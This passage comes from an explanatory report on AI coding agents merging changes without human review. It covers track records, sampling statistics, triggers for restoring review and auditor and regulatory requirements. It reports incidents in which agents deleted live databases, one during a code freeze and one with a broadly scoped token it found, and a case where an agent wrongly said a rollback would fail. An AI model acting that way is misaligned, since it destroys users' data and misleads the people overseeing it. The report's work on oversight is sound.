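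An agent's behavior also depends on its instructions. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) compared old and new versions of "skills", files that tell an agent how to do a type of task. On 80 tasks where the new version had added a rule, agents using it took the required action 23 percentage points more often on average. The researchers chose tasks for which the revision mattered, so a typical edit probably has a smaller effect. But a company that rewrites an agent's instructions without starting a new track record may be combining the records of two rather different agents.

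Records transfer even less well from one agent to another. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, followed merged pull requests in public GitHub projects for 90 days and looked for signs that developers had reverted them:

| Author | Merged pull requests with follow-up data | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% |
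| People | About 3,000 | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% |

The five agents had a combined revert rate of about 7.7%, mostly because Codex made three quarters of the changes. A company that chose Devin based on that figure would be relying mainly on Codex's record, and Devin's own revert rate was nearly twice the combined rate.

Kraishan doesn't establish that Codex wrote better code than Devin. People chose which agent to use for each task, and Codex may have received easier tasks. The human changes came from 810 projects that also used agents, whereas many of the agents' changes came from other projects. The study identified reverts from the wording of later commits to the file that each pull request changed most, so it may also have counted reverts of unrelated changes to that file. All the pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, so the figures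 are weak evidence about these companies' current agents.

These weaknesses are a good reason not to rely on another organisation's record. If Codex's revert rate is low because its tasks were easier, a company that gives it harder ones won't get the same results.

The ranking also depends on what the study measured. Claude Code's revert rate was close to the human rate, but 9.5% of its analysed pull requests contained a pattern associated with security flaws, about twice the human share. The size of its pull requests could explain much of this difference, since they had a median of 495 changed lines, compared with 52 for people. A company that is mainly worried about security needs a record of security faults, because an agent with a low revert rate could still introduce them.

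### When the agent changes

Between October 2025 and January 2026, Claude Code's longest turns (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth across model releases, which Anthropic takes as a sign that better models were not the only cause. One of the other explanations it suggests is that users' trust grew. If that is right, users seem to apply what they learned from one model to the next.

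Relying on an old model's record when a new one replaces it is often reasonable, since new models are usually better. But a model can improve on average and get worse at one company's particular task. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) found that using beliefs about the old system as the starting belief about the new one is too optimistic, even if the new one is certain to be better. One reason is that an improvement may turn frequent failures into rare ones, which a trial of the new system is less likely to reveal.

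Littlewood and colleagues instead ask how confident people are that the new system is no worse than the old one. Suppose a company knows that its old agent failed once in 1,000 changes and is 90% confident that the upgraded agent is no worse. In the remaining 10% of cases, the new agent could in principle fail every time. Before the company has tried it, the most pessimistic average failure rate is therefore about 10%:

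0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 100% ≈ 10%

A short trial reduces this quickly, because an agent that always failed would be caught on its first change. The worst-case average falls to about 0.5% after 10 clean changes and 0.14% after 100, according to a formula in the same paper. The old record is therefore very useful after an upgrade, provided the 90% is justified. But an agent that had become twice as bad, failing once in 500 changes, would still have an 82% chance of making 100 clean changes. The company would need thousands of changes to detect a decline of that size reliably.

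The 90% could come from the company's experience of earlier upgrades. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for the chance that a method will succeed next time after succeeding in all n previous attempts. If nothing was known about the method beforehand, that chance is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A company would therefore need eight upgrades in a row that made nothing worse to be 90% confident about the ninth. Few companies have measured eight upgrades, and a new model may differ from its predecessor in ways that earlier models did not.

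Additional old evidence can also count for less as it accumulates. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that has driven safely in winter and will now drive in summer. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, and 1,000 clean winter scenarios count as about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less because it can't remove the doubt about whether the seasons are comparable. The car's software stays the same, so the example is closer to moving an agent to a new codebase than to upgrading its model. The figure of 120 would also change with the assessor's beliefs, so a company shouldn't use it as a fixed conversion rate.

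Another option is to repeat old tasks with the new version. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) describes a developer who did this with past failures, including one in which an agent ran a command that wiped uncommitted notes. To test whether two of the other failures had stopped because the models had improved, the developer replayed them on older models and on another company's agent, three times per combination. Three runs are enough to notice a failure that happens nearly every time, but three clean runs are consistent with a failure rate as high as 63%.

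A company could get a larger sample by having the new version of the agent redo thousands of old changes overnight, but it would then face the test oracle problem of how to tell whether each result is correct. The tests that came with an old change may reject a good solution that differs from the original, or accept a bad one that fails in a way nobody anticipated. Replays are probably best for finding out whether the new version is clearly worse, and live changes for establishing how good it is.

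How much of an agent's record carries over after an edit should depend on the size of the edit. Correcting a typo in the instructions can leave the record intact, while a new model should start its own record and have less freedom at first. If every small edit reset the record, an agent whose instructions change weekly would never build one up. Repairs made after a failure need care too, since a new instruction that prevents one mistake may cause another. Repairs also bring diminishing returns. In test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the system's estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold.

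### RADAR's history test

Meta uses track records in RADAR, keeping a separate one for each runbook that its agent RACER follows, so a good record at removing dead code doesn't help a runbook that fixes broken tests. According to Adams and colleagues, a runbook qualifies if, over the past 60 days, it has caused no production incidents and has had low revert and human rejection rates. It must also have landed a minimum number of changes "to establish statistical confidence". Runbooks start with a low daily limit on changes, which Meta can raise to as many as 2,000 for those with established safety records. Meta permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents.

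Adams and colleagues don't say what the minimum number is, and it matters a great deal. A runbook that lands ten changes a day lands 600 in 60 days. If none of them causes an incident, that supports an incident rate below about 1 in 200. But in Meta's earlier data, the rate for changes in general was 0.17%, or about 1 in 590. A runbook with that rate would have a 36% chance of landing 600 changes without an incident.

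Requiring no incidents is therefore a weak test for a small runbook. A runbook would need about 54,000 clean changes, or 900 a day for 60 days, for its own record to support the rate of 1 in 18,000 estimated earlier for RADAR's changes.

The 60-day window also includes changes that landed yesterday. If faults take an average of 30 days to cause an incident, and the chance of a fault causing one is the same each day, only about 57% of the faults in the window will have done so by now. The 600 changes then support a rate of about 1 in 110. A longer window would help, but it would also include more changes made by older models.

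Reverts and rejections are more useful for small runbooks because they are more common. At Vercel's reported overall revert rate of 1.7%, 600 changes would include about ten reverts, enough to distinguish a poor runbook from a good one. Reviewer rejections can provide an even earlier warning, but they become less informative once a runbook qualifies because people then review fewer of its changes.

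Human review also affects a runbook's record before it qualifies, because people review its changes and can correct them. At the time of the study, 59% of the changes that RACER landed had needed no human revisions, which implies that people revised the other 41%. A clean incident record from this period is therefore partly due to the reviewers. A low rejection rate compensates for their influence only if Meta also counts the changes that people repaired instead of rejecting.

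Raising the daily limit gradually is a good idea in principle, but the size of each step matters. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a formal version for self-driving cars, called confidence bootstrapping, in which each stage of safe operation supports a somewhat larger next stage. If Meta knew only that a runbook's last 600 changes were clean and raised its limit to 2,000 a day, there would be only a 23% chance that the first day's changes would all be clean. To keep that chance at 90%, Meta could allow only about 66 changes before checking the results.

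Meta knows much more than this about most runbooks, and each change must still pass RADAR's other gates, so the real odds are surely far better. But then the main reason for allowing 2,000 changes a day must be that the task is simple and the gates are strict, at least until the runbook has a much longer record.

Adams and colleagues also do not describe a reset when Meta changes the model behind a runbook. A runbook could therefore qualify on the day of an upgrade with 60 days of evidence entirely from the previous model. Meta could instead return the runbook to its starting limit and raise that limit again as the new model's results come in. A runbook that makes 2,000 changes a day could collect 3,000 new changes in two days. One that makes ten a day would need 300 days, and Meta would probably have changed the model again by then.

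## Sampling unreviewed changes and restoring review

When a company stops reviewing an agent's changes, it no longer learns about the faults its reviewers would have caught. The agent's track record can then look better even as more faults reach users.

For example, an agent at the claims company makes 1,000 low-risk changes a month, and 20 of them contain harmful faults. Reviewers catch eight of these, and half of the faults that reach users come to light within the month. The company then stops reviewing:

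| | Faulty changes | Caught in review | Reach users | Recorded within the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With review | 20 | 8 | 12 | 14 |
| Without review | 20 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Without review, worse agent | 26 | 0 | 26 | 13 |

In the last row, the agent makes 30% more faulty changes than before and more than twice as many faults reach users, but the company records one fewer fault.

Reviewers can supply much of the evidence about faults. In Vercel's experiment, they requested changes on 0.9% of low-risk pull requests, while the team reverted only 0.2%. Some of those requests were probably about minor points, but a company that relied on reverts alone would miss all of them.

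Reviews can also produce less evidence while they continue. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI research projects on GitHub. By June 2026, people wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as on changes in early 2024. On other changes they wrote 46% as many, although they still reviewed about 80% of those changes, as before. Better code may explain part of the decline, but a company that only checked whether reviews took place would not have noticed the decline.

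Tracking what happens after a merge is a poor substitute for the missing reviews. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company that had told its engineers to double their output. Within a week of merging an AI-labelled change, engineers opened a bug fix in the same codebase 5.3 percentage points more often than after other changes. They also opened new feature changes 4.8 points more often, which faults should not affect, so they seem simply to have been busier rather than fixing more faults. Bug fixes followed 45.5% of changes within a week, and the study could not identify which of them repaired the earlier change.

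A company can also scan everything it merges. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) ran the static analysis tool SonarQube on 1,210 merged bug fixes written by agents, comparing the code before and after each one. Most of the new problems were code smells, signs that code will be hard to maintain, but some were severe bugs. Scanning every change is practical, but a scanner's general rules wouldn't cover the fact that claims have a fifth state.

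### Reading a random sample

The company has to keep reading some of the changes that no longer need review. It can draw a random sample after the changes merge, so that no author or agent knows in advance which ones someone will read. Whoever reads a change should treat it as if deciding whether to approve it, without first seeing what an AI reviewer concluded.

Reviews that authors request voluntarily can't replace this sample. At Vercel, 43% of low-risk changes still received a review, and 70% of those reviews had no comments. Authors chose which changes got a review, so those changes may contain more faults than the rest, or fewer if careful authors request reviews most often.

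*Review is the bottleneck now* (North, 2026) describes how an AI reviewer can be the only approver of low-risk changes at the backup company Rewind. When people also reviewed changes that the AI had approved, they agreed with it about 99% of the time. But those changes may not have been typical, and a person who sees an approval may be inclined to agree with it.

Rewind also holds a formal review every quarter, where it reads a sample of the AI reviewer's comments to check whether its judgment has drifted. Comments only show what the AI reviewer noticed, so Rewind would learn more about missed faults by reading a sample of the changes themselves. A quarter is also a long gap between reviews. Rewind merges over 1,000 changes a month and the AI reviewer approves about 40% of them, so more than 1,200 AI-approved changes could merge in that time. Rewind does have faster checks, including a system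 that automatically flags any incident linked to an AI-approved change.

### How large the sample should be

If a share p of changes contains a certain kind of fault, the chance that a random sample of k changes includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Share of changes with the fault | 30 changes | 100 changes | 300 changes | 1,000 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 96% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
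| 1 in 100 | 26% | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 10% | 26% | 63% |

The reader also has to notice the fault. If readers notice only half of the faults they see, the chance that a sample of 300 changes reveals a fault affecting 1 in 100 changes drops from 95% to 78%. The company would need to sample about 600 changes to get back to 95%.

Readers' mistakes matter less for deciding whether review is worthwhile. That decision depends on p × c, the chance that a change is harmful and that a reviewer would catch the problem. The sample measures this product directly, because a review would have caught every harmful fault that a reader finds. But readers of a small sample may be more careful than ordinary reviewers, which would make routine review look more useful than it is.

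Reviewing a help-page correction costs $10 and catching a harmful fault saves $500, so review pays for itself only if it would catch such a fault in more than 2% of corrections. If reviewers find no harmful faults in a sample of 149, the company can be 95% confident that the rate is below 2%, by the same calculation as for an agent's track record. Reviewing the sample costs about $1,500. If the company makes 2,000 corrections a month, reviewing them all would cost $20,000.

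Reviewing payments changes is worthwhile if at least 0.1% of them have defects. To show that the rate is lower, the company would need to check about 3,000 changes and find no defects, so it might as well keep reviewing all of them.

A sample can look clean because reviewers missed its faults, so the company should test the reviewers by adding a few old changes with known faults. Having faults to find may also help them stay alert when nearly everything they read is fine.

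Sampling is much better at measuring how common faults are than at stopping any particular one. If a company reads 5% of its changes and one change has a disastrous fault, there is only a 5% chance that anyone will read that change, and they may read it after the damage is done. Changes that could bankrupt the company still need review every time.

### Sampling more where risk is higher

The claims company could read more of the changes most likely to go wrong. Suppose that 1,600 of its 2,000 low-risk changes in a month edit text or styling, 400 affect what information a page displays, and it has time to read 100. A uniform 5% sample would include about 20 of the display changes. If eight of the 400 share a fault, the chance of reading at least one of them is about 34%. Reading 50 changes from each group instead raises the chance to 66%.

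The company then has to weight the results. If readers find one fault among the 50 text changes and five among the 50 display changes, the faults make up 6% of the sample. But display changes are half of the sample and only a fifth of the month's changes. The estimate for all 2,000 is

(1,600 × 2% + 400 × 10%) / 2,000 = 3.6%

Someone who works with claims should read some of the display changes, since readers from other teams might not know about the fifth state.

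### Tightening controls after damage

A company should tighten its controls immediately after a serious incident, even if the failure rate has not risen. But more code review is not always the right response.

In July 2025 an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). Lemkin had declared a code freeze, but the agent could still change the live system. It then wrongly told him that a rollback would not work, and he recovered the data himself. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, improving its rollback system and starting work on a planning-only mode. These were better remedies than more code review, because the agent did the damage by acting on the live database, not through a code change that was waiting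 to be merged.

A similar accident happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* says the agent, Cursor reportedly running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database while working on a test environment. The hosting company, Railway, gives its own account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab). The agent found an access token on the user's machine that covered the whole account, and used it to send a delete command to Railway's API, which lets programs control the service. Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo such a deletion, but the API deleted the database immediately. Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to the API, which protects customers from mistakes by scripts and people as well as agents.

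Amazon responded to outages with more review, although it disputes part of what the press reported. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes four high-severity incidents on its retail site in one week in March, including one that locked shoppers out of checkout for six hours. The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to sign off their AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Rogelberg that it had no such requirement, and publicly called reports of new approval rules for engineers using AI tools false. A reported 90-day reset required two reviewers for changes to critical systems. This is compatible with Amazon's denial because the rule applied regardless of who or what wrote the code.

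According to Amazon, the one incident that involved AI tools began when an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. As with the claims panel, a second reviewer who trusts the same wiki wouldn't help. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that internal documents attribute a much larger loss, 6.3 million orders in an outage on 5 March, to a change deployed without the formal documentation and approval process. Requiring a second reviewer for such a change only works if the deployment system blocks changes that haven't had a second review.

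An incident can't trigger a return to review until somebody notices it. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, and that one of these actions took about two months to detect and report. With a delay that long, the claims company would merge another 4,000 low-risk changes before restoring review.

### Rising failure rates

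Vercel set its stopping rules before its experiment began, which makes bad results harder to explain away. It would stop if the revert rate exceeded 5.1% (three times the baseline), if rollbacks exceeded 7.2 a week, or if the team turned against the experiment.

However, an overall revert rate isn't very sensitive to problems in unreviewed changes. If 58% of changes skip review and the rest keep their usual revert rate, the rate for unreviewed changes would have to rise from about 0.2% to about 6% before the overall rate reached 5.1%. Vercel also compared the revert rate of unreviewed changes with a separate 1% limit, which is much more useful.

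Limits should apply to rates, such as incidents per merged change, rather than counts. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* reports that the monitoring company averaged about 18.5 incidents a quarter in 2024, then had 32 in the first quarter of 2026 and 53 in the second. Merges had grown to about 2.5 times their earlier level. At the 2024 rate per merge, Honeycomb would have expected about 46 incidents in the second quarter, and the difference between 46 and 53 could easily be chance. Honeycomb concludes that incidents rose roughly in line with the number of changes.

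The comparison with the previous quarter is less reassuring, because incidents rose by two thirds while merges stayed roughly flat after Honeycomb allowed for some unusual weeks. If incidents occur independently, chance would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time. A company should therefore choose its baseline before it sees the results.

### Fixed thresholds and running tests

The simplest trigger is a fixed threshold, such as restoring review after any week with four or more reverts. Its weakness is that it counts each week separately, so three reverts a week for two months would never set it off.

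A running test carries evidence over from one week to the next. Suppose the claims company merges 100 unreviewed changes a week, normally reverts 1% of them, and wants to know if that rate doubles. It keeps a score that starts at 1. Each revert doubles the score, because a revert is twice as likely at a 2% rate as at a 1% rate. Each change that stays in place lowers the score by about 1%, because that outcome is slightly less likely at the higher rate (98% against 99%). The company never lets the score fall below 1, because a long good run could then hide a later decline. Statisticians call this a CUSUM (cumulative sum) test, since adding the logarithms of these factors gives the same result.

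| Rule for restoring review | Average time to a false alarm (rate still 1%) | Average time to an alarm after the rate rises to 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Four or more reverts in a week | 54 weeks | 7 weeks |
| Score reaches 20 | About 67 weeks | About 6 weeks |
| Five or more reverts in a week | 291 weeks | 20 weeks |
| Score reaches 100 | About 385 weeks | About 10 weeks |

If the company can tolerate a false alarm about once a year, the running test is only slightly better, and the weekly threshold is easier to explain. If it wants false alarms to be rarer, the running test detects the decline in half the time the threshold takes. A fixed threshold still works well for sudden failures, since if the revert rate jumped to 10%, the company would almost certainly see at least four reverts in the first week.

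Both methods still have the feedback problem if they count only reverts. The company could keep a second score that counts the harmful faults readers find in the random sample, because those faults can be counted before they surface in use.

### New models and new kinds of task

A new model or tool is a reason to check more changes even if nothing has gone wrong, because a decline in quality may take weeks to show up in the failure rate. But restoring full review each time may be impractical. Honeycomb moved from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7 and then 4.8 between February and June 2026, and each version replaced the previous one within about a month. The claims company could instead raise its sample from 5% to 50% for the first few hundred changes after an upgrade and keep full review for riskier kinds of change.

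An upgrade can also change how people use an agent. Between January and March 2026, the number of Claude Code users at Honeycomb rose only from 59 to 64, but average sessions per person rose from 21 to 70. Honeycomb says its engineers stopped closely monitoring each step and began to delegate. A record from January would mostly describe work that people had watched, so it would be a poor guide to March even if the two models were equally good.

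Rewind lists 13 ways its system could fail, including a model upgrade that worsens the AI reviewer's judgment without anyone noticing. In that system, when engineers tell the AI reviewer to stop raising a certain kind of finding, the instruction expires after 90 days unless someone justifies it again. Permission to skip review could expire in the same way, which would force the company to look at recent evidence even if no other trigger had fired.

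A new kind of task should start with full review, because it has no record of its own. The company may not notice when a task becomes a new kind. For example, an agent that corrects help pages could gradually begin editing the code that displays them. A rule that restores review when a change touches types of files outside the task's record would catch this.

### Pausing one kind of task

When a trigger fires, the company should usually restore review only for the kind of task that failed. If its agents do ten kinds of task and merge 100 changes a week in each, reviewing one kind at five minutes per change takes about eight hours a week. Reviewing all ten takes about 83 hours, and reviewers who suddenly face that much extra work are likely to skim.

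Separate triggers produce more false alarms in total. Ten running tests that each give a false alarm every 385 weeks will together give one about every 38 weeks. That rate is tolerable if each false alarm adds only a few hours of review.

A wider pause makes sense when other agents or tasks may share the cause. After an accident like the one at PocketOS, a company should suspend every agent that can reach a token with the same broad access, whatever its task. If an agent relied on an outdated wiki page, the company should also check other tasks that use the page.

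The company also needs a rule for ending the pause. An alarm often reflects bad luck as well as a real problem, so the task's results will tend to improve even if nobody fixes anything. A few good weeks are therefore weak evidence that a repair worked. The company should identify the cause, test the repair against the failure that set off the alarm, and then restart the count of clean changes.

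## What auditors and regulators ask for

Suppose the claims company sorts its changes by risk, samples the unreviewed ones and restores review when faults rise. An auditor asks why it lets an agent merge some changes without review, and the head of engineering replies that the agent has never let the company down. That may be true, but it is of very little use to an auditor.

Auditors test controls, the steps a company takes to prevent or detect errors and fraud, such as requiring approval before a merge. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditing US public companies. Under *AS 2201*, its standard on controls over financial reporting, an auditor tests a control's operating effectiveness, meaning whether it is operating as designed and whether the person performing it has the authority and competence to do so. An agent's good results don't establish this,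 because they show only that its code caused no trouble that anyone noticed.

### Why a good reputation is not evidence

AS 2201 ranks four kinds of test by how much evidence they ordinarily produce, from least to most: asking people questions, watching the control operate, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. Asking questions is not enough on its own to conclude that a control works. An agent's summary of the tests it ran probably deserves about as much weight as the head of engineering's answer to an auditor's question, because both come from the party under examination.

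A year without failures does not change this. Under the same standard, the severity of a weakness depends on whether there is a reasonable possibility that the controls would fail to stop or detect a misstatement in the accounts, and on how large it could be, not on whether one has occurred. If one engineer could change the payout code without anyone else's involvement all year, the company had a weakness throughout, even if the engineer was honest.

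Auditors may use other people's work, such as an internal audit team's tests. But the PCAOB tells them not to use the work of people with low objectivity, however competent those people are. The team that introduced the agent is therefore the least suitable to vouch for it, even though that team knows the most about it.

Memory is especially unreliable here. The auditor may ask about a change that merged eleven months ago, and the engineer who approved it may have left. The model may also have been replaced. Honeycomb, for example, went through three versions of Claude between February and June 2026. Once a provider retires a model, nobody can have it repeat its decision. People also can't remember a fault that nobody noticed, and they have little reason to remember a change that skipped approval and happened to work, so an engineer could honestly but wrongly recall a year without problems.

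A measured track record is more useful. AS 2201 lists a history of errors in an account among the factors that affect a control's risk, and auditors need less evidence for a lower-risk control. Good records of past outcomes could therefore reduce testing, but the auditor would still have to test the control.

### One sampled change

A SOC 2 Type 2 report, which many software companies commission for their customers, covers how controls operated over a period, often a year. An opinion under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) applies to a single date, the end of the financial year, but the auditor needs evidence that the controls worked for long enough before that date. If a company replaces human approval with a new automated gate in the last month of the year, the auditor may have too little evidence to test.

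If the claims company merged 12,000 changes during the year, the auditor first asks for a complete list of them. Under AS 1105, the PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, an auditor who relies on information from the company has to test whether it is accurate and complete, or test the controls that keep it so. One way is to compare the list with the company's release log. If the company had built the list from approved pull requests, it would omit any emergency edit made directly to the live system, and every change the auditor sampled would have an approval.

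Payment card industry assessors also start from the live system. Their instructions, reproduced in WithPCI's *Requirement 6.5.1*, are to pick recent changes and trace each one back to its documentation.

The auditor then draws 25 changes at random from the whole year. One of them, made by an agent in January, altered how the claims system rounds payouts.

| The auditor's question | What the company has to produce |
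|---|---|
| Why did the company make this change, and who asked for it? | The original request |
| Which code went live? | The commit hash of the merged revision and the release record |
| Did that revision pass its tests? | The results from the CI system, not the agent's account of them |
| Who approved it, and when? | An approval of that revision, dated before the merge |
| Did that person have the authority to approve it? | The list of authorised approvers as it stood in January |
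| Could the change have merged without approval? | The merge gate's settings in January and a log of later edits to them |

A change that worked can still fail several of these tests. The approver may be the engineer who gave the agent the task. The approval may be for an earlier revision, or the company may offer a screenshot of last week's settings, which doesn't show what they were when the change was made. If the agent used an engineer's account, the log may not show whether the engineer or the agent approved the change.

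Another change in the sample corrected a help page, and nobody reviewed it. This can be acceptable if the company's written policy lets changes merge without review once they have a low-risk label and passing tests. The auditor then tests that control instead, and the company produces the label, the test results, the policy in force on the day of the merge and proof that someone with authority had adopted it.

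If a company stops reviewing changes while its documented controls still require a colleague to approve every one, each unreviewed change is a deviation from those controls.

Finding no exceptions in a sample of 25 changes is modest evidence that the control operated and almost no evidence that the code was good. If 2% of the year's changes had bypassed the control, there would still be a 60% chance that none of them appeared in the sample. With 95% confidence, the result shows only that the bypass rate was below about 11%. AS 2201 also doesn't require a control to be perfect.

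Auditors can often test automated controls with less work. AS 2201 generally treats them as lower risk when the company's general IT controls are effective. For a fixed rule in the merge gate, the auditor could inspect the rule, watch the gate block an unapproved test change, and check who could edit the rule during the year.

An AI reviewer that can approve changes is harder to classify. It runs automatically, but its decisions require judgment and can vary, and the standard lists the significance of the judgments involved as another risk factor. An auditor would probably have to sample its decisions much as they would a person's, and consider whether a new model counts as a new control.

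### Who has to approve a change

Most companies satisfy their auditors with the same control, a pull request that a colleague of the author approves before it merges. Platforms can enforce it and auditors recognise it, so many people assume that the law requires it. The texts themselves differ a good deal:

| Rule | Applies to | Must a human approve each change? | Must the approver be independent? |
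|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2, criterion CC8.1 | Companies that commission a SOC 2 report | No | No |
| SOX and AS 2201 | US public companies | No | No, but fraud risk often makes it necessary |
| PCI DSS 6.2.3 and 6.5 | Companies that handle payment card data | Only where they review code manually | For manual review, yes; otherwise they must separate roles |
| EU DORA regulation's technical standards, Article 17 | Financial firms in the EU | Not explicitly | Yes |
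| 21 CFR 11.10 | Companies that keep electronic records for the US Food and Drug Administration | No | No |

### SOC 2 and Sarbanes-Oxley

SOC 2 examinations use the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants' *Trust Services Criteria* (2020). The criterion for changes, CC8.1, which G5 Cybersecurity's *COSO* reproduces, requires a company to authorise, design, develop or acquire, configure, document, test, approve and implement changes to infrastructure, data, software and procedures "to meet its objectives".

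CC8.1 requires approval but does not specify who gives it, or whether the approver can be the change's author or a machine. Cloudaware's *CC8.1 The entity authorizes, designs, develops or acquires, configures, documents, tests, approves* lists the criterion's "points of focus", such as "Authorizes Changes" and "Documents Changes". These suggest what a good control might cover, and a company can meet the criterion without satisfying all of them. The institute revised the points of focus in 2022 but did not change the criteria, according to EY (2022).

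A company can therefore design a control in which no person reads a low-risk change. It still has to persuade the auditor that the control is suitable, and customers who read the auditor's report may decide that it isn't. For example, a policy that lets agents approve payments code without human review could satisfy the wording of CC8.1 and still lose the company a client.

SOX requires managers of public companies to assess their internal controls over financial reporting each year, and at larger companies an outside auditor also gives an opinion on those controls. The Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019) describes reliable financial information as a key responsibility of management. A company can't pass that responsibility to the supplier of its coding agent.

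Neither the Act nor AS 2201 requires anyone to review code. Auditors start from the financial statements and work down to the controls that could prevent a material misstatement, meaning one large enough to matter to investors. They can skip controls whose failure could not reasonably lead to one. Corrections to the claims company's help pages are therefore irrelevant to the audit, while changes to the payout code are likely to be in scope because payouts go straight into the accounts. Meta goes further than the texts require and sends all code in scope for SOX to a person for review.

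Auditors usually raise separation of duties when they assess fraud risk. AS 2201 directs them to evaluate whether a company's controls address the risk of fraud, including the risk that managers override other controls. A company probably can't address that risk if the same engineer can instruct an agent to change the payout code and then approve the change.

Under AS 2201, a small company with too few employees to separate duties can use alternative controls, which auditors then assess. The claims company might have its finance team compare each day's payouts with the approved claims. A compensating control like this counts only if it is precise enough to catch a misstatement that could be material, so having a manager glance at the monthly total would not be enough.

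### Payment cards

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) is a contractual requirement for companies that handle card data, not a law. According to Bright Defense's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Sets New Baseline For Cardholder Data Security*, version 4.0.1 was still current in mid-2026, and the council that maintains it collected comments on it until 20 July.

Requirement 6.2.3 covers software that a company writes or commissions for itself. Before releasing it, the company must review the code for vulnerabilities and fix any it finds. As reproduced in WithPCI's *Bespoke and custom software is reviewed prior to being released into production*, the requirement allows manual review, automated review or both.

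Requirement 6.2.3.1, as reproduced by WithPCI, sets extra conditions for manual review. The reviewer must know about secure coding and must not be the author. Management must also approve the change before release, and the approver cannot be the author or the reviewer. Manual review therefore requires at least three people for each change, compared with none at this step for a company that relies on a tool.

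Automated review does not remove the need for approval. Requirement 6.5.1 applies to every change to a live system within the standard's scope. The company must document the reason for the change, its effect on security and its approval by "authorized parties". It must also test the change and have a procedure for returning to a secure state. The requirement does not state that an authorised party has to be human, but the guidance printed beside it refers to individuals with the authority and knowledge to understand the change's impact.

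Requirement 6.5.4 in the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) separates roles between live systems and the environments where developers build and test, so that only reviewed and approved changes go live. According to the accompanying explanation, two people would then have to collude to hide fraud. Strictly, the requirement separates the people who work in the two environments rather than the author from the approver. Where staff are few, one person may hold both roles if other procedures, such as separate accounts for each role, keep them accountable.

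The PCI Security Standards Council has since published *AI Principles*, which advises against letting AI systems give management-level approvals, because they cannot take on responsibility. It also advises against automating the entire path from writing software to deploying it with no human involved. The guidance says an AI system may carry out actions that a person has authorised, such as installing security patches. In that example, a risk analysis could justify anything from separate approval for each system to "a blanket-level approval".

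The claims company could try to extend this to routine corrections by having a named manager approve the whole class of changes in advance. That goes beyond the example, and an assessor might not accept it for code that handles card numbers. The principles are only guidance, so an assessor can't fail a company merely for departing from them.

### European financial firms

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers banks, insurers and other financial firms. Its rules on changes are in a set of technical standards, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024). These rules are the strictest of these texts on who may approve a change.

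Article 17 applies to "all changes" to software, hardware, systems and security settings. A firm's procedures must include mechanisms to keep the functions that approve changes independent of those that request and implement them. The firm must also verify that each change meets its security requirements and document the change's purpose, scope, timing and expected outcome. It must have a way to abandon the change or recover if it fails.

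"Functions" suggests parts of an organisation rather than individuals. On a strict reading, approval by a colleague on the same team might fall short, because the same function would be requesting, building and approving the change. Many firms rely on this kind of approval. The standards also require controls to be proportionate to a firm's size and complexity, so a supervisor may well accept same-team approval at a small insurer and reject it at a large bank.

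Article 17 doesn't state that the approver must be human, but an AI reviewer that the development team configures would be hard to call an independent function. The firm would have a better case if a separate risk department wrote the approval rules, controlled the merge gate's settings and was accountable for the results. The article requires independence for all changes but doesn't state that someone must approve each one individually, so approving a narrow class of changes in advance may comply. The article doesn't settle the point, and a firm should ask its supervisor before relying on this reading.

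Approving changes after release is riskier, because Article 17 provides for documenting, assessing and approving them afterwards only in emergencies. A help-page correction isn't an emergency, so reviewing a sample of merged changes can help find faults but can't replace approving them before release.

Article 16 also requires source code reviews that include static testing, which analyzes code without running it, and dynamic testing, which analyzes code as it runs. Tools can do most of this testing. Article 21 requires firms to limit shared accounts and ensure that users can be identified for their actions at all times. A firm whose agents work through employees' accounts would struggle to meet this requirement. Some smaller firms follow a simplified framework, but Advisera's *Article 38* shows that they also need a change management procedure covering all changes.

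### Drug and medical device records

Part 11 of Title 21 of the US Code of Federal Regulations covers electronic records that companies keep under Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules, such as records of how a factory made a batch of medicine. eCFR's *§ 11.10 Controls for closed systems* requires companies to use secure, computer-generated audit trails that record the date and time whenever an operator creates, modifies or deletes a record. Changes may not obscure the earlier information, and the company must keep the trail at least as long as the record and make it available to the FDA.

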